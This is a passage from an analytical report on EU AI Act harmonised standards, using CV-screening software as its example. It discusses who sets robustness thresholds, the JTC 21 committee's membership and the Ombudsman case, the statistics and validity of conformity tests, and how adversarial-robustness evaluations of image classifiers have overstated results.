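A more flexible clause fixes the metric and lets the provider set the threshold, with reasons. In the same misspelling test, the provider chooses a limit of ten places, arguing that recruiters usually read well past the shortlist. The same software now passes with its result of eight places, but this shows only that it stayed within a limit that suited its provider. If the provider has to publish the result, an employer can still compare it with a rival's and ignore both limits. A provider who picks the limit after seeing the result can always pick one that the software meets, which is presumably why Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds beforehand.

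The loosest clause requires a documented choice of both: "The provider shall select robustness metrics suited to the intended purpose, set acceptance criteria, and record the reasons." This provider chooses to measure how many candidates stay on the shortlist and sets the minimum at 85 percent. Eighteen of the 20 stay, which is 90 percent, so the software passes again. The pass proves that the provider thought about robustness, wrote down its reasoning and met its own criterion. A competitor might choose a metric that doesn't involve misspellings, and then nobody could compare the two products. But the clause does work for X-ray software, and it lets a provider adopt a better metric as soon as one appears. The provider's metric may even be the better one here, since a candidate who drops from 60th to 75th place has probably lost nothing.

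So the same software fails under one clause and passes under the other two. If the Commission cited any of the three without restriction, a provider who followed it would get the same presumption of conformity. A fixed test isn't necessarily the best choice, though, because the strict clause makes every provider in Europe use the misspelling test even if it turns out to predict failures in real hiring poorly.

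### Which kind of clause the drafts contain

The draft on risk management requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It leaves those levels to the provider, who writes a policy for deciding what is acceptable, sets criteria for each remaining risk and for all of them together, plans and carries out tests, and keeps the results in a file. The annexes on the objective evidence behind the criteria and on interference with fundamental rights are informative, which means that they give guidance but impose no requirements.

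The provider of the CV software therefore has to estimate how likely it is to wrongly rank qualified applicants lower, judge how serious that would be, and compare the result with a limit the provider has set itself. Two providers could follow the standard faithfully and set very different limits. But because the standard requires objective criteria, a provider can't just state that the risk is "low", and an authority reading the file will at least find a limit it can question.

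The text of the risk management standard is not stable yet. Its May 2026 draft lists prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, as a document that readers need in order to apply it. By July, prEN 18229-1 covered only logging. The drafters will have to correct the reference, and a provider who wants to follow the risk management standard in full may have to wait for at least one other standard.

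For accuracy and robustness, the JRC's 2024 brief also points towards documented choice. It questions whether a general standard can set the right metric and pass mark for every AI system, or list every technique that makes a system robust. It calls for general rules requiring providers to choose metrics suited to the intended use, test under defined conditions, and be able to show that their choice was sound. For data quality, it goes further and calls for standards to define what evidence a provider needs for its choices. If the robustness standard did the same, the third kind of clause would become much stronger. The CV provider would have to do more than explain why it picked the shortlist metric; it would need evidence, perhaps from earlier hiring rounds, that the metric corresponds to how the software behaves in use.

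More specific documents could then fix metrics for particular technologies. JTC 21 is working on evaluation methods for computer vision and, with the international bodies, on methods for systems that process language. The language document would be relevant to software that processes CVs. ETUC says it contains quantitative metrics and requirements on how to apply them, which suggests a clause that fixes a metric, though not necessarily a threshold.

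The European Commission's own criteria favour tighter clauses. The Commission says staff from its AI Office and the JRC will assess the AI standards, using a checklist originally written for outside consultants. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the firm and its resources. A clause that lets each provider choose its own robustness metric fits these criteria poorly. EN 18286 can hardly satisfy the last criterion either, since Article 17 is about the firm, so the Commission must be applying the checklist with some flexibility.

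The drafters have to write one robustness standard for CV-screening software, X-ray software and everything else that the Act treats as high-risk, which pushes them towards open-ended clauses. The Commission then examines whether those clauses are objective enough. A validated robustness metric for CV-screening software wouldn't remove this difficulty, because a metric for ranking candidates doesn't carry over to other systems. The standard's breadth can therefore delay it or make it vague even where good metrics exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, expected the committee's standards to be vague. It described them as "procedure- and documentation-oriented" and proposed a separate benchmarking institute for the questions that the committee avoids or answers badly.

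### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. The group objected that JTC 21's members, the interests they represent and the minutes are not public, and that big technology companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, including a requirement that consultants disclose their clients.

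The figures on participation conflict. The unsigned article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 23 academics (16 percent of the committee) and 13 people from civil society (9 percent), which implies a total of roughly 145 people. According to ETUC, the committee's own survey in spring 2025 received 146 answers from 195 eligible participants, and the sample may not be representative. The European Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts in this survey.

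Both could be right. Academics and civil society make up a quarter of the campaigners' count, so public authorities and independents would have to supply the rest of the majority. That depends largely on who calls themselves independent. A consultant who advises technology companies might claim to be independent in a survey, but the campaigners would want to know who the clients are. Outsiders can't settle this, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

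Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for their standards work in all fields, including AI. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

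CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work, but anyone interested can comment at the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to publicise the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Readers can use these channels to follow the timetable, but not to find out who argued for which test. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not disclose one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

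The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September 2025. In her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she considered the Commission's monitoring role largely clarified by April 2026 but transparency still unresolved. The Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them, and she suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. At that time, however, the Commission had completed this review only for the quality management standard, and not yet for any test of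 robustness or bias.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Corporate Europe Observatory has a more fundamental objection, which balancing the committee would not resolve. Its researcher Bram Vranken called it "deeply problematic" that the Commission delegates public policymaking on AI to a private body. Standards for lifts and toys also involve judgements about acceptable danger, but Gornet and Maxwell note that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to certify respect for fundamental rights. The Ombudsman made a similar point when she opened the case, writing in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

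The Commission replies that drafting needs people with technical knowledge, many of whom work in industry. Providers are also the main users of the standards. If the Commission applied its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, it would have to exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. The Commission adds that it decides whether to cite a standard, and that member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

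The argument about expertise is convincing for designing a test, since an engineer at a company that sells CV software probably knows better than a member of parliament which misspellings change a ranking. The argument is much weaker for setting the threshold, because whether applicants should have to accept an average shift of five places or ten is not an engineering question.

Who makes that decision depends on which of the three kinds of clause the standard uses. If the standard fixes the threshold, the committee decides, so its membership matters a great deal. If the provider sets the threshold, the committee's membership matters less, but the decision has moved even further from public institutions. The draft on risk management lets the provider set it. The company that sells the CV software would decide how much risk of wrongful rejection applicants have to accept, and an authority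 would see that limit only if it asked for the file.

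## What a test must show before a legal decision can rest on it

Once the committee or the provider has set a limit for CV-screening software, somebody has to measure the software against it. Speed cameras are an example of mature measurement. Everyone agrees what speed is. Engineers have checked the camera's readings against cars whose speed they knew by other means. Two cameras on the same road give nearly the same figure for the same car, and the manufacturer states how far a reading may be off. There is also a reason for the speed limit, which is that pedestrians are more likely to die when faster cars hit them.

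A mature measurement has a defined property, evidence of validity, agreement between laboratories, a stated uncertainty, and a threshold tied to harm. A metric that lacks some of these can still help a developer see whether this week's version is better than last week's. A legal decision requires stronger evidence because the result determines what a company may sell, and a mistake can harm people who had no part in the test. AI evaluations often lack the first requirement, a defined property. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured.

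### Agreement between laboratories

The usual reference on agreement between laboratories is the international standard ISO 5725. Its first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, divides the accuracy of a measuring method into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, and precision is how close the results are to one another. Under repeatability conditions, the same people repeat the test with the same equipment within a short time, so that everything that influences the result stays constant. Under reproducibility conditions, some or all of these factors change, typically because another laboratory does the work.

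Part 2 of ISO's standard (2025) describes an experiment for estimating both, in which each laboratory measures the same sample several times. The model is y = m + B + e, where y is a single result, m is the average over all laboratories, B is one laboratory's steady deviation from that average, and e is the random error of one run. The spread of e gives the repeatability standard deviation, and the spread of B and e together gives the reproducibility standard deviation.

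Suppose several laboratories measure the error rate of the same CV software, meaning the share of applications it judges wrongly. Each laboratory asks its own panel of recruiters which applicants are qualified. When one laboratory repeats the test, its results have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The panels disagree about borderline applicants, so the laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 1 point. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(0.3² + 1²), or about 1.04 points. If the legal limit is 2 percent, one laboratory could easily find 1 percent and another 3 percent without either making a mistake. A provider that reported only its own laboratory's repeatability, 0.3 points, would make the test look far more precise than it is. Giving every laboratory the same marked applications would bring the results closer together, but they would then all depend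 on one panel's opinions.

ISO 5725 assumes that everyone measures the same item in the same way. This is hard to achieve with software whose provider updates it every month, or whose answers vary by chance. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that AI standards should require measured properties to be stable rather than outputs to be identical. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random choices), then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changes.

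### Passing by luck

Even a perfectly true and well-defined test can give the wrong result by chance, because a laboratory can examine only some of the cases that a system will handle. Suppose the law allows an error rate of at most 2 percent and the CV software's true rate is 2.5 percent, so it should fail. The laboratory draws 200 applications at random and passes the software if it makes no more than four errors (2 percent). The software makes five errors on average in a sample of that size, so a slightly lucky draw is enough for it to pass.

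The chance of exactly k errors is C(200, k) × 0.025ᵏ × 0.975²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 200. That gives 0.6% for no errors, 3.2% for one, 8.3% for two, 14.0% for three and 17.7% for four. These add up to 43.8%, which is how often software that breaks the law passes. With 1,000 applications and a limit of 20 errors, the same calculation gives about 18%.

Suppose the provider tries five independent sets of 200 applications and reports the best result. The software fails any one set with a probability of 0.562 and fails all five with a probability of 0.562⁵, or about 0.056, so it passes at least one about 94 percent of the time. If the provider combined the same five sets into a single test of 1,000, the software would pass 18 percent of the time. This can happen without bad faith, since developers routinely test their products repeatedly. Article 9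 requires providers to define metrics and thresholds in advance, but it does not limit how many test sets they may try.

One protection is to have an outsider hold the test data. In August 2026, NIST started a programme that assesses models on data their developers have not seen, initially for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

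Another protection is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the pass mark, set so that borderline products rarely pass by luck. The standard could set the pass mark so that software exactly at the 2 percent limit passes no more than 5 percent of the time. The table compares the unlawful software with a good competitor whose true error rate is 1 percent.

| Test | Most errors allowed | Software with a true rate of 2.5% passes | Software with a true rate of 1% passes |
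|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, no guard band | 4 | 44% | 95% |
| 200 cases, guard band | 0 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 1,000 cases, no guard band | 20 | 18% | over 99% |
| 1,000 cases, guard band | 12 | 0.3% | 79% |

With 200 cases, the guard band stops nearly all the unlawful products. Even a provider that picks the best of five sets would get the unlawful software through only about 3 percent of the time. But the guard band also stops most of the good products, and their providers would have every reason to complain. A guard band determines who bears the burden of uncertainty, and only a larger test reduces that burden for everyone.

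When police subtract a few kilometres per hour from a camera reading before fining a driver, they are using a guard band in the driver's favour. A market surveillance authority has to make a similar allowance when it tries to rebut a presumption of conformity. ISO points out that a small gap between a test result and a specified value may be only random error, in which case it does not establish a real deviation. Software exactly at the 2 percent limit makes eight or more errors in 200 cases about 5 percent of the time. An authority that accepts a 5 percent risk of a false accusation would therefore need to find at least eight errors, a measured rate of 4 percent. Software with a true error rate of 2.5 percent makes that many only about 13 percent of the time. If the test for entering the market has no guard band, a slightly unlawful product therefore has a good chance of passing it, and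 an even better chance of staying on the market afterwards.

These figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the applications the software will process in use. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's statisticians analysed the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population. A statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each question can narrow the uncertainty, but it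 requires more assumptions. The legal question under the AI Act is how a system treats people in use, so a score on a fixed test set can answer it only if the set represents those people.

### Measuring the right thing

A larger sample doesn't help a test that measures the wrong property. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies a social science approach to this problem in computer science. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, such as pupils' test scores, and each step of the inference relies on an assumption that may be false. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting number reflects the construct.

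Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American hospitals used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software treated patients' future costs as a measure of their needs. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra care were Black, although Jacobs and Wallach note that racial differences in health might suggest the opposite pattern. Even if the software had predicted costs perfectly, it could have failed to select people who needed help.

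"Qualified for the job" is a construct too. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to an accuracy score for the CV software.

| Aspect | Question | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Experienced recruiters read through the rankings |
| Content validity | Does the metric capture the whole property and nothing else? | Look for recruiters' habits in the past decisions that serve as correct answers |
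| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, validated measures of the property? | Compare rankings with the results of practical work tests |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something unrelated? | See whether rankings follow applicants' postcodes |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict relevant facts that played no part in building it? | Compare rankings with later performance in the job |
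| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what researchers expect of the property? | See whether relevant training raises rankings where training is known to matter |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use the measure? | See whether applicants start writing CVs for the software |

For a legal test, predictive validity probably matters most, because the law is meant to prevent harm in use. Face validity is the easiest to obtain and the weakest evidence. Convergent validity can mislead when two measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores for the risk of reoffending will agree if both treat arrests as a measure of crime, and their agreement then hides the error. Two CV products trained on recruiters' past choices would agree for the same reason.

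Poor reliability can also reveal poor validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score must have reflected something else.

Validity is a matter of degree, as Jacobs and Wallach insist. Citing a harmonised standard is much closer to a yes-or-no decision, even though the Commission can restrict the citation. Somebody therefore has to decide how much evidence of validity is enough for a presumption of conformity, and that decision is partly a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer would do.

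### How often researchers check

The best evidence on current practice concerns benchmarks for language models, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark, all from the proceedings of six leading conferences and none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed the initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened out unsuitable ones to leave 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and analysed the final 445.

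Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers merely suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. For their test items, 12.3 percent relied solely on data that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0 percent did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of using convenient data with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence of the ability to do arithmetic with harder numbers.

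The review's own measurements are imperfect. A second reviewer independently examined only 46 of the papers, and agreement between the two was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages that depend on judgement, such as how many definitions are contested, are therefore rough. It is easier to establish whether a paper reports uncertainty, and the figure for that is the worst in the review. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most benchmark authors wanted to compare models and never meant to certify products, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to write a legal test. But a committee looking for a ready-made metric will find many benchmarks like these.

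Public bodies have started to write down better testing practices. In January 2026, NIST released for public comment a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, and following it gives no legal protection.

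In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, to justify the link between the two, and to check that the test has enough cases. It also warns that wanting to automate scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. Evaluators of CV software would then favour agreement with past decisions, which a computer can count in seconds, over later job performance, which takes a year to observe.

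The Network points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires evidence that evaluations are reproducible and valid, both within the test and outside it. The Commission asked for much less evidence of this kind when it requested the standards for high-risk systems, even though those standards can give a presumption of conformity and the Code does not.

### Judgement in the measurement of accuracy

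Accuracy is the property in Article 15 that specialists understand best, and a developer can calculate it in one line of code. But in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices that the calculation does not settle: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what threshold to set.

One example is an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If 20 of 10,000 moles are malignant, a program that calls every mole harmless is right 9,980 times, which is also 99.8 percent, but it misses every cancer. Specialists therefore also use recall, the share of real cases that the system finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

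The same choice arises in hiring. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. Product A shortlists 60 people, of whom 54 are qualified. Product B shortlists 150, of whom 90 are qualified. A makes 52 errors and B makes 70, so A is more accurate (94.8 percent against 93.0). A also has higher precision (90 percent against 60). But A rejects 46 qualified people and B only 10, so B has higher recall (90 percent against 54). B is the better product if rejecting a qualified applicant is more than one and a half times as bad as shortlisting an unqualified one, but no experiment can determine whether it is that bad.

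The Network also uses hiring as an example, and says that the choice between recall and precision may depend on the business's objectives. That is sensible advice for an evaluator working for an employer, but it is less obviously right under a law meant to protect applicants, who lose much more from a wrongful rejection than an employer loses from an unnecessary interview.

Choosing the test data also takes judgement. A test set may have the right proportions of women and of older applicants but hardly any older women, so nobody notices how the software treats them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe this problem for skin images and add that several images may come from one patient. Because those images are not independent, two hundred of them may carry no more information than a much smaller random sample. The probabilities calculated above would then be too optimistic.

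A common way to set the threshold is to compare the system with people who do the same work, such as dermatologists, but the benchmark could be the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the system's role. An app that replaces a specialist's check-up should do better than the specialist, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor might help even with a lower score. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore leave thresholds to standards for particular sectors. The AI Act at least makes this judgement explicit by requiring the provider's technical documentation to justify the chosen metrics and report accuracy for the relevant groups of people.

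An overall score also hides how a system fails. Two systems can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A deployer can work around only the predictable failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 AI models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the ability to recognise likely failures barely improved. The comment describes these findings as preliminary because they come from few benchmarks.

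### What made imperfect measures tolerable in engineering

Engineers could reply that hardly any test meets all these conditions, and that society would have few machines if regulators had waited for perfect tests. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) explains, for example, that nobody can test software exhaustively. Under the EU's earlier medical device laws, notified bodies therefore expected manufacturers to have their whole quality system assessed, including how they developed the software and monitored it after sale. On this view, process requirements are a reasonable way to compensate for a limited test, and it would be wrong to dismiss an AI standard for containing many of them.

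The reply is a good one, but those fields had other safeguards to make up for weak tests. An outside body examined the manufacturer's work. In aviation, according to Princeton University, a system must meet stricter targets if its failure would have worse consequences, and confidential incident reports have taught the industry a great deal. Bisconti and Galisai propose something similar for AI where nobody knows the right threshold. The provider would release the system in stages, starting with a few users, and watch for early signs of harm.

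AI in medical devices can inherit much of this, but CV-screening software cannot, at least not yet. No outsider examines it before sale. The provider must monitor it after sale, but that depends on somebody noticing the failures. When a heart monitor misses an irregular heartbeat, the patient may well return to the hospital, where doctors can trace the error. When CV-screening software wrongly rejects an applicant, she applies elsewhere, and the rejection looks correct in the employer's records. An employer could find some of these errors by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants without telling the interviewers how the software had ranked them.

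## What robustness tests measure and miss

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, whereas an accuracy score describes only how it handles inputs like those in the test. ISO (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Each test can cover only a few circumstances, so a system that passes may still fail in others.

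### Four properties under one name

CV-screening software has to cope with several kinds of change. Some are random noise, such as typing errors or smudged letters in a scan. The conditions of use can also change, as when an employer starts recruiting in Austria and receives CVs with a different layout and unfamiliar school certificates. Some applicants deliberately alter the input, for example by hiding keywords in white text on a white page. Parts of the system can also fail. For instance, a file converter might drop the second page of a CV, so that the software ranks it on the first page alone.

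Each of these needs its own test. A laboratory can produce typing errors automatically, but it has to collect real Austrian CVs, pay someone to try to trick the software, and switch off components to see what happens.

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a simple image classifier multiplies each colour value in a picture by +1 or −1, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is above zero. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 values. If noise moves each value up or down by one step at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √3,072, or 55 steps. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the total the same way, which moves it by 3,072 steps. Real networks are more complicated, but they too can withstand a lot of noise and fail under a much smaller,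 carefully chosen change.

The most developed robustness metrics concern deliberately altered images. Article 15 of the AI Act covers deliberately altered inputs in its paragraph on cybersecurity, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. A robustness standard that used these metrics would therefore mostly test cybersecurity in the Act's terms.

### Accuracy under a bounded change

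An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Before testers can count such failures, they have to say which alterations they allow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, allow every altered version z of an input x for which d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is a measure of distance and ε is the largest permitted change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, then express accuracy as a function of ε:

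ρ(ε) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ ‖δ*(xᵢ)‖ > ε ]

Here n is the number of test images, δ*(xᵢ) is the smallest alteration that makes the model misclassify image xᵢ, and ‖δ*(xᵢ)‖ is the size of that alteration. The square bracket equals 1 if the size is larger than ε and 0 otherwise. Suppose the smallest such alterations for five images have sizes 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, where 0 means the model misclassifies the unaltered image. If ε is 8, only the last two sizes are larger than ε, so the accuracy is 40 percent. If ε is 4, the accuracy is 60 percent.

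The size of an alteration depends on how it is measured. The most common measure for images, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the limit on the change, written ε, is often 8/255, which lets every value move by up to eight steps. Another measure, ℓ0, counts how many values change, regardless of how much. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model may withstand small changes all over a picture and still fail when someone changes a few pixels a lot, and that existing benchmarks do not cover such sparse changes. Rankings also depend on ε. When they moved it away from the usual value, all ten models they ranked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shifted by at least two places.

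Researchers usually choose a small ε because people cannot see changes of that size. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes images within such a distance as visually identical, so the correct answer must be the same for both. This reasoning does not carry over to CVs, because changing one character can turn "3 years' experience" into "8 years' experience", which ought to change the ranking. No formula can decide which changes leave an applicant's merits the same, so someone who knows about hiring would have to.

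### No failure found, or no failure possible

Testers cannot try every allowed alteration of an image, so they use a search program, called an attack, to look for a harmful one. Suppose the attack misses the alteration of size 5 in the third image above and finds only one of size 10. With ε at 8, the tester reports 60 percent accuracy, although the true figure is 40 percent. An attack can make a model look more robust than it is, but never less. A high score may therefore come from a robust model or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues note that the standard test cannot distinguish between the two.

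Formal methods can close this gap by treating the network as a mathematical function and trying to prove that no allowed alteration changes its answer. According to ISO (2023), the result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A legal standard built on these methods would need a rule for inconclusive results, since treating them as passes would reward systems that are too complicated to analyse.

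*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a program has proved robustness within the allowed set. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. For one model that recognises handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.96 percent under Croce and Hein's attacks and certified accuracy was 93.32 percent, so the true figure on those images lies between the two.

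Such proofs are hard to obtain for larger systems. The 2026 work on certified accuracy still used a seven-layer network and sets of small images, as is usual in this research. ISO also warns that a proof about one test image does not extend to other images. Even if a program proved robustness for every image in a test set, the result for new images would still be a statistical estimate. Each proof covers only the allowed set of changes. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes many colour values by far more than eight steps, so a proof at 8/255 does not cover tilted images.

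### How published scores fell

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the values slightly in those directions, brings the image back within the allowed limits if it has exceeded them, and repeats. If a model has no usable gradient, the changes are aimless and the attack finds no harmful alterations, even though they exist.

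Athalye and colleagues looked for this problem in nine methods that researchers had presented at a leading conference in 2018 as robust against attackers with full access to the model. They found unusable gradients in seven, and defeated six of those completely and one partly. One method replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, which makes the model's output jump instead of changing smoothly. Its inventors had measured an accuracy of 80 percent. Athalye and colleagues worked out the direction of attack from a smooth approximation, attacked the unchanged model, and cut its accuracy to 30 percent. The same training without the encoding gave more than 30 percent. Another method resized and padded each picture at random, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging over the random choices,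 and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

Experts designed these attacks by hand for each method. Croce and Hein showed that a fixed procedure could replace much of that work. Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks with preset options and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. They applied it to 49 models from recent papers, excluding models that behave randomly. All but one scored lower than the published figure, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30.

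The errors were large enough to reverse rankings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one model's published accuracy under attack was 66.9 percent and another's was 62.5 percent. Under AutoAttack, they fell to 26.9 and 59.5 percent. A buyer who trusted the published figures would have picked the much weaker model. Nothing suggests the researchers were dishonest, and Croce and Hein observe that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines evaluated robustness incorrectly.

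Both measurement and models have improved since then. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model it lists classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28 percent under attack at the usual limit of 8/255, so invisible changes cause it to misclassify another 18 percent. Bunzel also compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness, and for image classifiers a strict threshold for one may make the other harder to meet.

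*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tests still rely on mismatched models, unverified software and unequal computing budgets. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven ImageNet models score between 2 and 6 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images, and two of them swap ranks depending on the attack. Scionis and colleagues have built combinations of attacks that match or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 models they held back for testing, so AutoAttack isn't a definitive test either. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, argues that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers.

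A model's score under attack can be useful, but it can reflect only the attacks known at the time of the test. A standard that kept the best attack of 2018 as its test would have certified models that researchers could break completely by 2020.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers

ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, is the closest thing to an official handbook. It divides methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, such as misspelt CVs, and anyone with the same data can repeat them. Empirical methods, such as field trials, also involve expert judgement, so a second team may reach a different result.

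| Part | Subject | What a good result shows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of all three kinds of method | Nothing by itself, because this part gives only background | ISO technical report from 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | A stated property holds throughout a stated set of inputs | International standard since August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Performance on chosen data stays within a chosen limit | Draft of December 2025 |

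CEN and CENELEC adopted the first part unchanged in December 2023, according to CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). It is a technical report, and following it creates no presumption of conformity. The report acknowledges that, in practice, each of these methods provides only a partial indicator of robustness. The vote on the third part has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development.

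That third part, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, is the most relevant to CV software. It requires an organisation to describe the conditions in which its system is meant to work and to say whether a test stays within them. If a speech recogniser is built for the German spoken in Germany, a test with a bad microphone stays within those conditions, but a test with Austrian German does not. The draft also calls for tests that combine several disturbances, and for regular tests on fresh data once the system is in use. These requirements are sensible, and the tests on fresh data are the best protection in the series against conditions that change slowly.

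The pass mark is less convincing. One of the draft's main methods compares performance under normal and difficult conditions, and treats the system as robust in that respect if the drop is smaller than a threshold the organisation has set and justified. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points. CV software that is right 60 percent of the time on clean CVs and 58 percent on misspelt ones passes. A competitor that scores 95 and 88 percent fails, although it is far better in both conditions. A separate accuracy requirement could exclude the first product, but the second would still fail.

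The draft has only a short clause on deliberate attacks. It suggests measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum alteration and names PGD and an older, one-step attack among the possible methods. The CIFAR-10 model that fell to 26.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack kept 69.6 percent against an improved version of PGD alone. A provider could therefore follow the clause and still overstate accuracy under attack by more than 40 percentage points.

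### When the data change by themselves

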